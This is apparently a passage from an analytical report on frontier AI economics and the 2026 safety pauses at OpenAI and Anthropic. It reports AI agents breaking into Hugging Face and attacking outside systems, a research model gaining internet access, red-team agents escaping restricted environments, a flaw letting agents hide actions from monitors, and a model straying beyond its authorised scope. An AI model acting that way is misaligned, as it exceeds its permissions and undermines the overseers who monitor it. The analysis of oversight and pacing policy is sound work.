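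The Business Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop "the most advanced and capable AI models". Companies list every risk they can think of in these warnings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement alone is weak evidence of what drives Anthropic's decisions, but it is stronger when combined with the sales figures.

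Some of the capital invested in AI companies comes from within the industry. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. At the November listing Anthropic sold shares worth 81.3 billion dollars to the public, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as a record. Separately, a group of companies including the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom invested 26 billion dollars. A supplier that invests in its customer gets some of the money back as sales, so it may invest even if it doubts the customer's eventual profits. The public buyers had no such reason to invest, and at the offering price they valued Anthropic, including employees' options and restricted shares, at about 1.5 trillion dollars, or 22 times its latest annualized revenue. That price makes sense only if they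 expect much larger gains than Anthropic has had so far.

### Weak and late gains for customers

The gains from AI are less evident among the companies that buy it than among those that sell it. McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of firms with more than a billion dollars in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on their earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Managers reported these figures themselves, and a yes-or-no question can't show whether the effect grew at firms that already reported one. Still, the share should have risen if agents were quickly making their users more profitable.

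Research on programming, where AI has improved a lot, points to one reason. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If the two percentages describe the same programmers, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. Jones's weak links, the tasks that machines can't yet do, would produce this pattern.

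Anthropic's customers spend as though they benefit from its AI. The Indian Express reports that for every 100 dollars a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about 900, even after accounting for those who left or cut back. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least 100,000 dollars over twelve months, up from about 950. Some may still be experimenting, or buying because their competitors do. But the builders receive the money either way, and in the short run their gains, rather than their customers', finance the next model.

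Customers' gains also matter in the longer run, because firms eventually stop paying for tools that don't help them. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, in which case the company could struggle to meet its commitments. Its annual revenue needs to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. No company has yet shown that AI can earn that much, so the later part of the chain rests on a forecast.

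### Can mistaken expectations keep a race going?

Weak gains don't refute the ladder argument if builders act on the gains they expect. Suppose a model costs 100 billion dollars, and its builder believes it has a 20% chance of earning a trillion. The expected return is 200 billion, so the builder goes ahead. If the true chance is only 5%, the expected return is 50 billion and the investment is a bad one, but the model still exists. Any danger it poses depends on what it can do and how people use it, and hardly at all on whether it recovers its cost. Rivals may also take the spending as a sign that the builder knows something, and invest more themselves.

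Contracts can prolong the effect. A company that can't cancel its contract for computing power has a strong reason to use that power, most obviously to build a more capable model that brings in new customers. If sales disappoint, its managers may feel more pressure to hurry, since slowing down would reduce revenue but not the bills. Anthropic is not yet in that position. Its cash at the end of September, the proceeds of the listing and the separate investment come to about 237 billion dollars, more than three times the commitments due within a year.

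A race that rests on mistaken expectations could still end in two ways. Models may stop improving, which would make the gains disappointing but also slow the approach to any dangerous threshold. Or investors may change their minds. The Business Times reports that stock markets fell sharply in October on doubts about debt-funded spending on AI. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after it disclosed financial details at a private event.

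Investors kept putting money into AI despite these doubts. Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta was seeking up to 95 billion dollars from investors during the same period. Three weeks after its filing, Anthropic sold its shares above its planned price, and they opened a third higher. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) quotes an investment manager who suggested that investors were moving on from funding "compute at any cost" and would now judge companies by what they achieve with it. If investors become this selective, companies whose models fall behind will find it harder to raise money. Total spending might fall, but each company would have a stronger reason to stay ahead.

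### When better AI helps build the next model

Better AI can also help build its successor directly. A developer could keep a new model to itself, earn nothing from it, and still use it to write the software for the next one. A halt on releases would therefore not prevent this use.

In its amended filing, Anthropic describes successive versions of Claude as part of a feedback loop. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Claude also runs experiments, prepares training data, and automates tests and safety audits, while engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing the work. Since April, the company's monthly use of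 Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares.

These are all Anthropic's own figures, and most measure activity rather than progress. If Demirer and colleagues' finding holds inside the company, 45 times as much code means far less than 45 times as much progress. Pricing Claude's work at customer rates may also greatly overstate what it contributes to the next model.

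In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this estimate, so the trend may partly reflect how those models judge their own work.

OpenAI made a similar claim that month in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying that by its own measurements it had built an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and choose the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), someone had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher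 by March 2028.

This help doesn't yet amount to a runaway process. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole project would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Nearly all of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest. The actual speed-up today could be greater than 1.35 times, because Claude also assists with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise the work it does lead.

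The loop is self-sustaining only if each improvement produces another at least as large, without more people or chips. Even a large speed-up does not guarantee this. Let r be the size of each improvement divided by the size of the one before. With r = 0.5, an initial gain of 10 points brings another 5, then 2.5, and the total never exceeds 20. With r = 1.1, the gains keep growing, from 10 to 11 to 12.1 and so on. The ratio depends on how much a better model speeds up research and how much harder each new discovery is than the last. Neither company has published a measurement of r. Their figures show that AI now does a good deal of the work, which could be true whether r is above or below 1.

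For now, the loop strengthens the chain but does not replace it. Anthropic's enormous orders suggest that it expects to need far more computing power however much Claude contributes, and it needs customers and investors to pay for that. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, though, closing the loop is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails. That gives builders a reason to pursue a development that Anthropic itself warns could pose a considerable safety risk.

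### The reasons builders give

Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, usually talks about medicine. In a message on the day of Anthropic's IPO, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he recalled losing his father to a disease that later became curable. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects AI's biggest humanitarian benefits to come from biomedicine. He foresees many more candidate drugs that are safer and more effective, treatments for diseases that are now untreatable, and entirely new kinds of therapy.

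If recent trends continue for another year or two, he expects AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but a candidate drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. He wants regulators to accept simulations in place of some slow experiments, which could shorten the wait. Without such changes, a system powerful enough to be dangerous would arrive years before most of the medicines that justify building it. This delay matters because Jones found that longer lives are the best reason to accept a large risk. A pause in AI development would also postpone the medicines, and some people would die waiting, but faster drug approval could save some of the same lives without making AI more dangerous.

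Money is one motive, but Anthropic's structure limits what its shareholders can demand. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. As a public benefit corporation, the company has to weigh its shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. The founders could therefore give up revenue without the public shareholders voting them out. But they would still need money to meet their commitments, and they hold shares themselves.

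Amodei also wants influence over how the technology develops. According to Moran, he said at the listing that the aim was to make the industry better, whether Anthropic was "winning or losing at any given time". This motive can lead the same person towards caution or speed. A company that hopes to set an example has to stay near the frontier to be good enough for others to notice.

Others say the technology will arrive whatever they do. Yudkowsky and Soares collect several such statements in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book. Elon Musk once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In June 2025 he said he had been dragging his feet on it until he realised it was happening with or without him. He said he could be either a spectator or a participant, and "I'd rather be a participant".

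The phrase "someone else will" can express two beliefs. A builder may fear that a worse rival will win, which is the rivalry motive. Or, like Musk, a builder may think that staying out would change nothing, and so see no reason to give up the rewards. The second belief is partly self-defeating, because a well-funded newcomer adds to the competition for customers and researchers, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model extra teams usually increase the danger.

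The same reasoning is more persuasive for an individual employee. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an OpenAI researcher who understands the danger but thinks that OpenAI, or failing that Google, would destroy the world anyway. Suppose that taking the job raises the risk of extinction by only a tenth of a percentage point. At the value Jones puts on a life, that added risk of death costs the researcher 10,000 dollars, far less than a salary of several hundred thousand. Pay, status and the prospect of being on the winning side can thus attract people who are neither deluded nor unusually selfish.

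A few people don't think human extinction would be much of a loss. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it is so bad if humans are not the final form of intelligent life. In the stopping calculation, someone who really held this view would put a low value on V, the loss from disaster, and keep building better AI at risks that almost everyone else would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is more common for builders to believe extinction would be bad but not treat the danger as an emergency.

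### Normalised risk and optimism

Yudkowsky and Soares think that explanations based on incentives contain some truth but are overstated. They put more weight on a professional culture that has grown used to extreme risk. Engineers generally design a bridge so that its chance of serious structural failure over fifty years is below 1 in 100,000. Amodei's estimate of the chance of a civilisational catastrophe, 10 to 25%, is at least ten thousand times higher. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

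The comparison is not quite fair, since society might accept more risk for longer lives than for a bridge. Engineers also base their figure on measurements and long experience, while AI researchers are guessing. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the researchers are guessing, but conclude that a field that can't calculate its risks has less reason to proceed.

Anaesthesia is a better parallel, because anaesthetists did tolerate an avoidable danger for years. For more than two decades from the 1950s, between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 died. In the 1980s anaesthetists adopted simple standards for monitoring patients and reduced deaths about a hundredfold. They had studied the problem all along, but according to Hyman and Silver, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, they had probably come to see each death as tragic and unavoidable. The case offers some hope, because the profession changed its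 habits. But anaesthetists could count deaths to check whether the new standards worked, and if AI has a hidden threshold, its builders may get no such count before they cross it.

Optimism is the other main part of the explanation. People tend to underestimate how long a complex project will take and how much will go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses other engineers' specific warnings, and puts the chance of trouble at 20% at worst. They also suspect that some executives repeat the arguments for danger without believing them. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Yudkowsky and Soares see none of the horror in such remarks that they would expect from someone who meant them. They admit that this is a guess, and outsiders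 can't confirm it.

They spoke to many of the founders beforehand, and they report that the people who expected disaster did not start AI companies. This selects for optimists even if everyone judges the danger honestly, so the argument does not depend on guessing anyone's hidden motives. Imagine five equally able people who put the chance of catastrophe at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60%. If only those with estimates below 15% start companies, the builders' average is 7.5%, while the whole group's is 27%. More information may not remove the difference, because people with the highest estimates keep leaving the field to others. Amodei is a partial counterexample, since he builds frontier models despite giving a range of risk that most people would find alarming.

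Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it doesn't matter much which of these reasons motivated which person, because people have often done profitable things that later destroyed them. They may be right when it comes to predicting a race, since incentives and optimism both push builders forward. But the difference matters for stopping a race, because strong evidence of danger could change an honest optimist's mind but would do little to restrain someone who already believes in the danger and expects a rival to go ahead.

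## What AI companies did when safety cost them time

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time for safety while competitors kept releasing models. That conduct is a better guide to what builders would do near a dangerous threshold than what they say about their motives. A builder brakes if it reaches the next level of capability later than it could have, and stops if it gives up that level until someone solves a safety problem, however long that takes. The premise that no builder stops in time can be true even if builders brake a good deal, since one that pauses for six weeks can still go on to reach the catastrophic level. Braking reduces the danger only if people use the time to make the next step safer.

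### Pledges that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. A new clause allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

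This reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI's filters prevent little harm. But a second AI system that escapes its developer's control adds a danger of its own. The clause also gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standards, which is how Carlsmith's spiral begins.

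In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its 2023 promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The revised policy uses similar logic to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leading team that can see its rivals takes precautions in proportion to its lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Dario Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the lead is usually small.

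Anthropic also warned investors in its S-1 that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to a passage quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a software developer who uses Claude. Together with the two policies, the warning suggests that both companies planned for the possibility that rivals would make caution too great a disadvantage.

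### Six decisions to wait

Both companies nevertheless held back models or paused training several times in 2026. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes their summer pauses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* report how OpenAI's second pause ended. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) covers the release OpenAI shelved. Tech Trenches and Lotz give the details of Anthropic's other two delays.

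| Decision | Reason given or reported | What continued | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back its model Mythos, February to June | Too dangerous for the public | Sales of other Claude models | When the model became available, but not when it was ready |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, August | Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face | Release of GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September | OpenAI's own account |
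| Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks, summer | Two incidents involving its own agents | Sales of released models | Anthropic's own account |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access | Sales of released models | OpenAI's own account, three weeks after the pause ended |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Worse results in safety tests | Sales of the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, and work on GPT-6.2 | That the model never went on sale |
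| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model, November to at least January | To protect the model's weights and improve its alignment | Smaller experiments, and two releases on 9 November | A disclosure in the S-1, but neither date |

OpenAI's August pause covered only some of its training, although its *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The September pause was broader and included evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. Before ending it, OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training after 11 days. OpenAI itself set the conditions for resuming and decided that it had met them.

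OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. For three weeks, a rival relying on public information could not have known whether OpenAI was still paused. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, lags like this make restraint harder to maintain.

Outside reviewers had some access to OpenAI, but not enough to settle whether it was safe to continue. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported on 22 October on a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, one flaw they found could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

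OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a finished product. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better model. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters.

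The first delay, when Anthropic held back Mythos, was the longest. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing on X in October that it had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". An unauthorised group still gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it in April. If Amodei is right about the lead, the delay fits the revised pause policy, since Anthropic waited when it had time to spare.

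### The delay of pretraining

According to Amodei, no security incident or credible worry about one prompted the November delay, which sets it apart from the summer pauses. After the August pauses, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI had asked for this kind of delay. Nolan quotes him as hoping the companies would act "proactively" next time.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the delay. Dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. The company has repaired over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, which makes the models' weights harder to steal. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continues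 and will recover part of the lost time, though Amodei says by no means all of it.

Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay. It is nearly half the gap between the leading companies if they are three months apart. As a rough estimate, if new models caused all of the third quarter's $5.4 billion revenue growth and every later model arrived six weeks late, quarterly revenue would be about $2.5 billion lower until Anthropic caught up. The true figure could be much smaller, because later stages of training can still improve existing models and Anthropic may make up some of the time.

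Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. That could cost it revenue sooner, but it had already released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began. OpenAI had not yet announced the pause, so Anthropic may not have known about it, and the release is poor evidence that Anthropic was deliberately exploiting it. The release better supports the claim that one company's pause doesn't slow frontier AI development if the others carry on with their existing plans.

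By mid-November, OpenAI had fallen behind on at least one measure. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored about 57 points on an index of general capability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, at a lower price per use than Astra's launch price. GPT-6.2 Astra raised OpenAI's score to 62, still behind Anthropic's. It is unknown how much of this gap the pauses caused, because the companies' release schedules also differed.

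Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last of them nearly two weeks before Amodei announced his delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's proposals, contrasts these releases with Anthropic's calls for a slowdown. It quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

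In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, write that the September pause had "a real competitive cost", and that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. This kind of doubt can start a race in a trust dilemma. OpenAI also has an interest in making this complaint, because it would like its competitors to slow down.

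### Proposals for a joint slowdown

The first proposal was an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary. Nolan reports that the summer's incidents prompted the letter. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours, though it is easier to support the ability to slow down than an actual slowdown.

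On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gives is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. The other is that the Hugging Face incident convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would not have helped, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, whereas today's provide plenty of useful evidence. He believes an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

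The plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so they can check whether the company keeps its commitments. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law would prevent such agreements. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

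*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on the pace of the frontier. UA.News adds that companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally, or selling it. A regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous.

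### How a waiting period would work

Amodei wants Congress to set a speed limit by requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build a better one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. As an experiment, Anthropic has agreed to wait 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones. Safety work is exempt. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

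The effect depends on how much faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. Call that ratio k, and let W be the length of the wait. Researchers can keep working with the old model in the meantime, so for a project longer than the wait, the time lost is

W × (1 − 1/k).

If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait delays the next model by just over two days, and a 90-day wait by 15 days. If it makes research three times as fast, the delays are about nine days and 60 days. The rule therefore delays development only slightly at first, and more as the danger of a runaway process grows.

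A wait also limits how often a new model can help build its successor. Even if AI could do all the research and training instantly, this could happen at most 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, six times with 60 days and four times with 90. At present rates of progress, Anthropic's own 14-day rule is close to a practice run, because the wait is less than a third of the 48 days between the releases of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The proposed legal minimum would be longer than that gap.

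None of this limits how much more capable each new model may be than the last. A company could wait 90 days and then use its new model to build one far more capable than any before it. Pachocki's proposal addresses that problem.

### Limits based on capability

*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki published his plan on 22 November with Altman's backing. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One possible condition for crossing it is a replacement for the tools that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, since he expects those tools to become less reliable.

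To measure capability, Pachocki proposes perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. The model gives a probability p to each token, or piece of text, that actually comes next. Over N tokens, the log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and a lower value means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki's essay, gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on the company's own code. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these values correspond to average probabilities (strictly, geometric means) of 37%, 40%, 47% and about 50% for the correct next token.

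Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that he does not know what the new abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is unusually direct support for the premise of a hidden threshold, and it comes from a company that is still building AI. Developers could use perplexity to tell that they had reached a new level, but not whether that level was dangerous. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity.

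The measure also misses improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Companies also test on different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the head of Microsoft's AI division doesn't consider different companies' scores directly comparable, and that Pachocki set no first limit or date. Pachocki recognises most of these weaknesses and wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

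Pachocki also acknowledges that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such knowledge often makes the race riskier. Openness about capability is therefore safest when it comes with an enforceable limit, which the industry doesn't yet have.

The Altman–Brockman statement came out on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. It proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman believe that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They give no numerical limit or timetable and do not say who would enforce the limits. In a post quoted by NDTV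 Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

### Has there been a race to the top?

Amodei believes competition can also make companies safer. In this "race to the top", companies compete for staff, customers and reputation, and so adopt each other's good practices. He says he asks new recruits who were attracted by one of Anthropic's safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He concedes that commercial competition also creates a race to the bottom.

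Amodei objects to treating AI as a throw of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, as the ladder does, because the probability depends on how carefully people build it. In the stopping calculation, a builder can therefore reduce p as well as choose when to stop. If careful companies also reduce p for everyone else, they could make the race safer by staying in it.

There is some evidence that AI companies also compete on safety. After Anthropic promised to allow embedded evaluators, the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match the commitment. Both companies also built similar systems that watch their agents and interrupt suspicious activity. Nolan observes that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to appear more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. When OpenAI published its perplexity scores, the forecaster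 Daniel Kokotajlo thanked it for sharing more than Anthropic had.

But the companies' own incidents explain much of this without any race to the top. Both had discovered in July that their agents had attacked outside systems, which gave each a reason to improve its monitoring whatever the other did. The direction of any influence is also unclear. OpenAI brought in outside investigators and announced its training pause before Anthropic did, so if one copied the other in August, Anthropic probably copied OpenAI.

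That possibility undermines the case for staying in front. Amodei says that a company can do more to raise other companies' standards if it leads, but he admits that leading also accelerates the field, and that a company that is behind can still raise standards to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that competitors may copy good practices but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He thinks Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to compete on safety, which is a bad trade if even the best standards aren't safe enough. He also suspects that some applicants may praise a practice to fit in, and so mislead rivals about how much it matters.

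Suppose that Anthropic's example lowers the risk from each generation of AI by a fifth, but competition from Anthropic leads the industry to build a quarter more generations before it solves the safety problem. If the risk from each generation is small, the total risk stays about the same. Nobody knows the real size of either effect. The race to the top has also failed to preserve the commitments that would delay companies most, since Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. The practices that spread most easily, such as monitoring and outside review, let companies keep building.

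### Delays that outsiders cannot verify

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new run begin. The company also decides when its security is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, which is allowed, and what counts as capability work. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

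Two sources provide some indirect confirmation. Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that it had recently decided to delay pretraining by more than a month. The critic accepts that some delay probably occurred, because false statements in such a document carry legal risk. METR, which worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, reported that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Embedded evaluators could confirm more if they were free to publish the dates of training runs and a record of which jobs used a new model.

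Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, makes a related criticism of the August pauses. He told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing rather than improvised slowdowns, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. His objection would apply even if every company had described its pauses honestly.

### Timing around the stock market listing

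Amodei's first essay appeared ten days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and his second appeared eleven days after the company listed on the Nasdaq. Tech Trenches says that warnings about AI repeatedly coincide with product launches and fundraising, and suggests that they help sell the company. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the delay, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Tech Trenches admits that it cannot prove anyone chose the dates for commercial reasons.

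The pattern is weaker than it looks because Anthropic had so many commercial events that autumn. Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November, 69 fell within eleven days of the Opus 5.5 release, the S-1 filing, the November releases or the listing, so a date chosen at random would probably have looked suspicious too. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay to investors as a risk before the listing. But afterwards it presented the same delay as an example of responsible leadership.

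The stronger part of the criticism is about what Anthropic chose to delay. Its new models came out before the listing, and the delayed training run would not have produced revenue for some time. A company that only wanted to look cautious at little immediate cost might have made the same choice, but so might a company that was cautious, since security matters most before there are new weights to steal.

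### Incumbents and cartels

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. According to Freedom Bunker, he also thinks companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out competitors. The proposed law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so it would spare most small companies. But a smaller company trying to reach the frontier would face the same testing, evaluators and waiting period as Anthropic, with far less money. If the danger comes from capability, exempting that company would defeat the law's purpose, so publicly funding its compliance costs would be a fair remedy.

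A leaked proposal gives critics a better reason for distrust. According to Tech Trenches, journalists obtained a draft bill in October that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Within days, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state law. In his November essay, Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can add to, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz supports both positions. They would protect the public better than the draft, but they haven't yet been written into a bill.

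An agreement between competitors to slow down might also violate American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Each company can delay its own model, but the law is most likely to prohibit joint restraint, which works best in the game-theory models. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. He also says that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without losing commercial advantage. That makes such an agreement easier to keep, but it would also make a regulator suspicious.

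Prices can help distinguish a safety agreement from an ordinary cartel, whose members want to charge more. In November OpenAI cut the price of using Astra by 20%, and GPT-6.2 Sol roughly matched the old Astra's index score at about a sixth of its cost per task. This is vigorous competition, but it is weak evidence of how the companies would behave under a future agreement. A law or regulator that openly set the pace of development would reduce the risk of collusion and would also bind companies that refused to join.

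### Braking without stopping

In these six decisions, the companies slowed down but did not stop. OpenAI resumed training after each of its pauses, and after shelving one model it produced another that outperformed the Astra already on sale. Anthropic eventually released Mythos and intends to begin pretraining in January if it is satisfied with its preparations. Neither company's leaders claim to be doing more than slowing down. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and Altman and Brockman consider it imperative to keep building smarter systems.

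The delays are also short compared with the one or two years Amodei wants. Six weeks is at most about a ninth of that. If METR's central estimate held for progress in general, a company working at twice its former speed could stop for six weeks and, six weeks after resuming, be as far along as its old pace would have taken it. Such a delay may still be useful for protecting the weights of a dangerous model, which doesn't necessarily take a year, but it helps much less with alignment research that might need several years.

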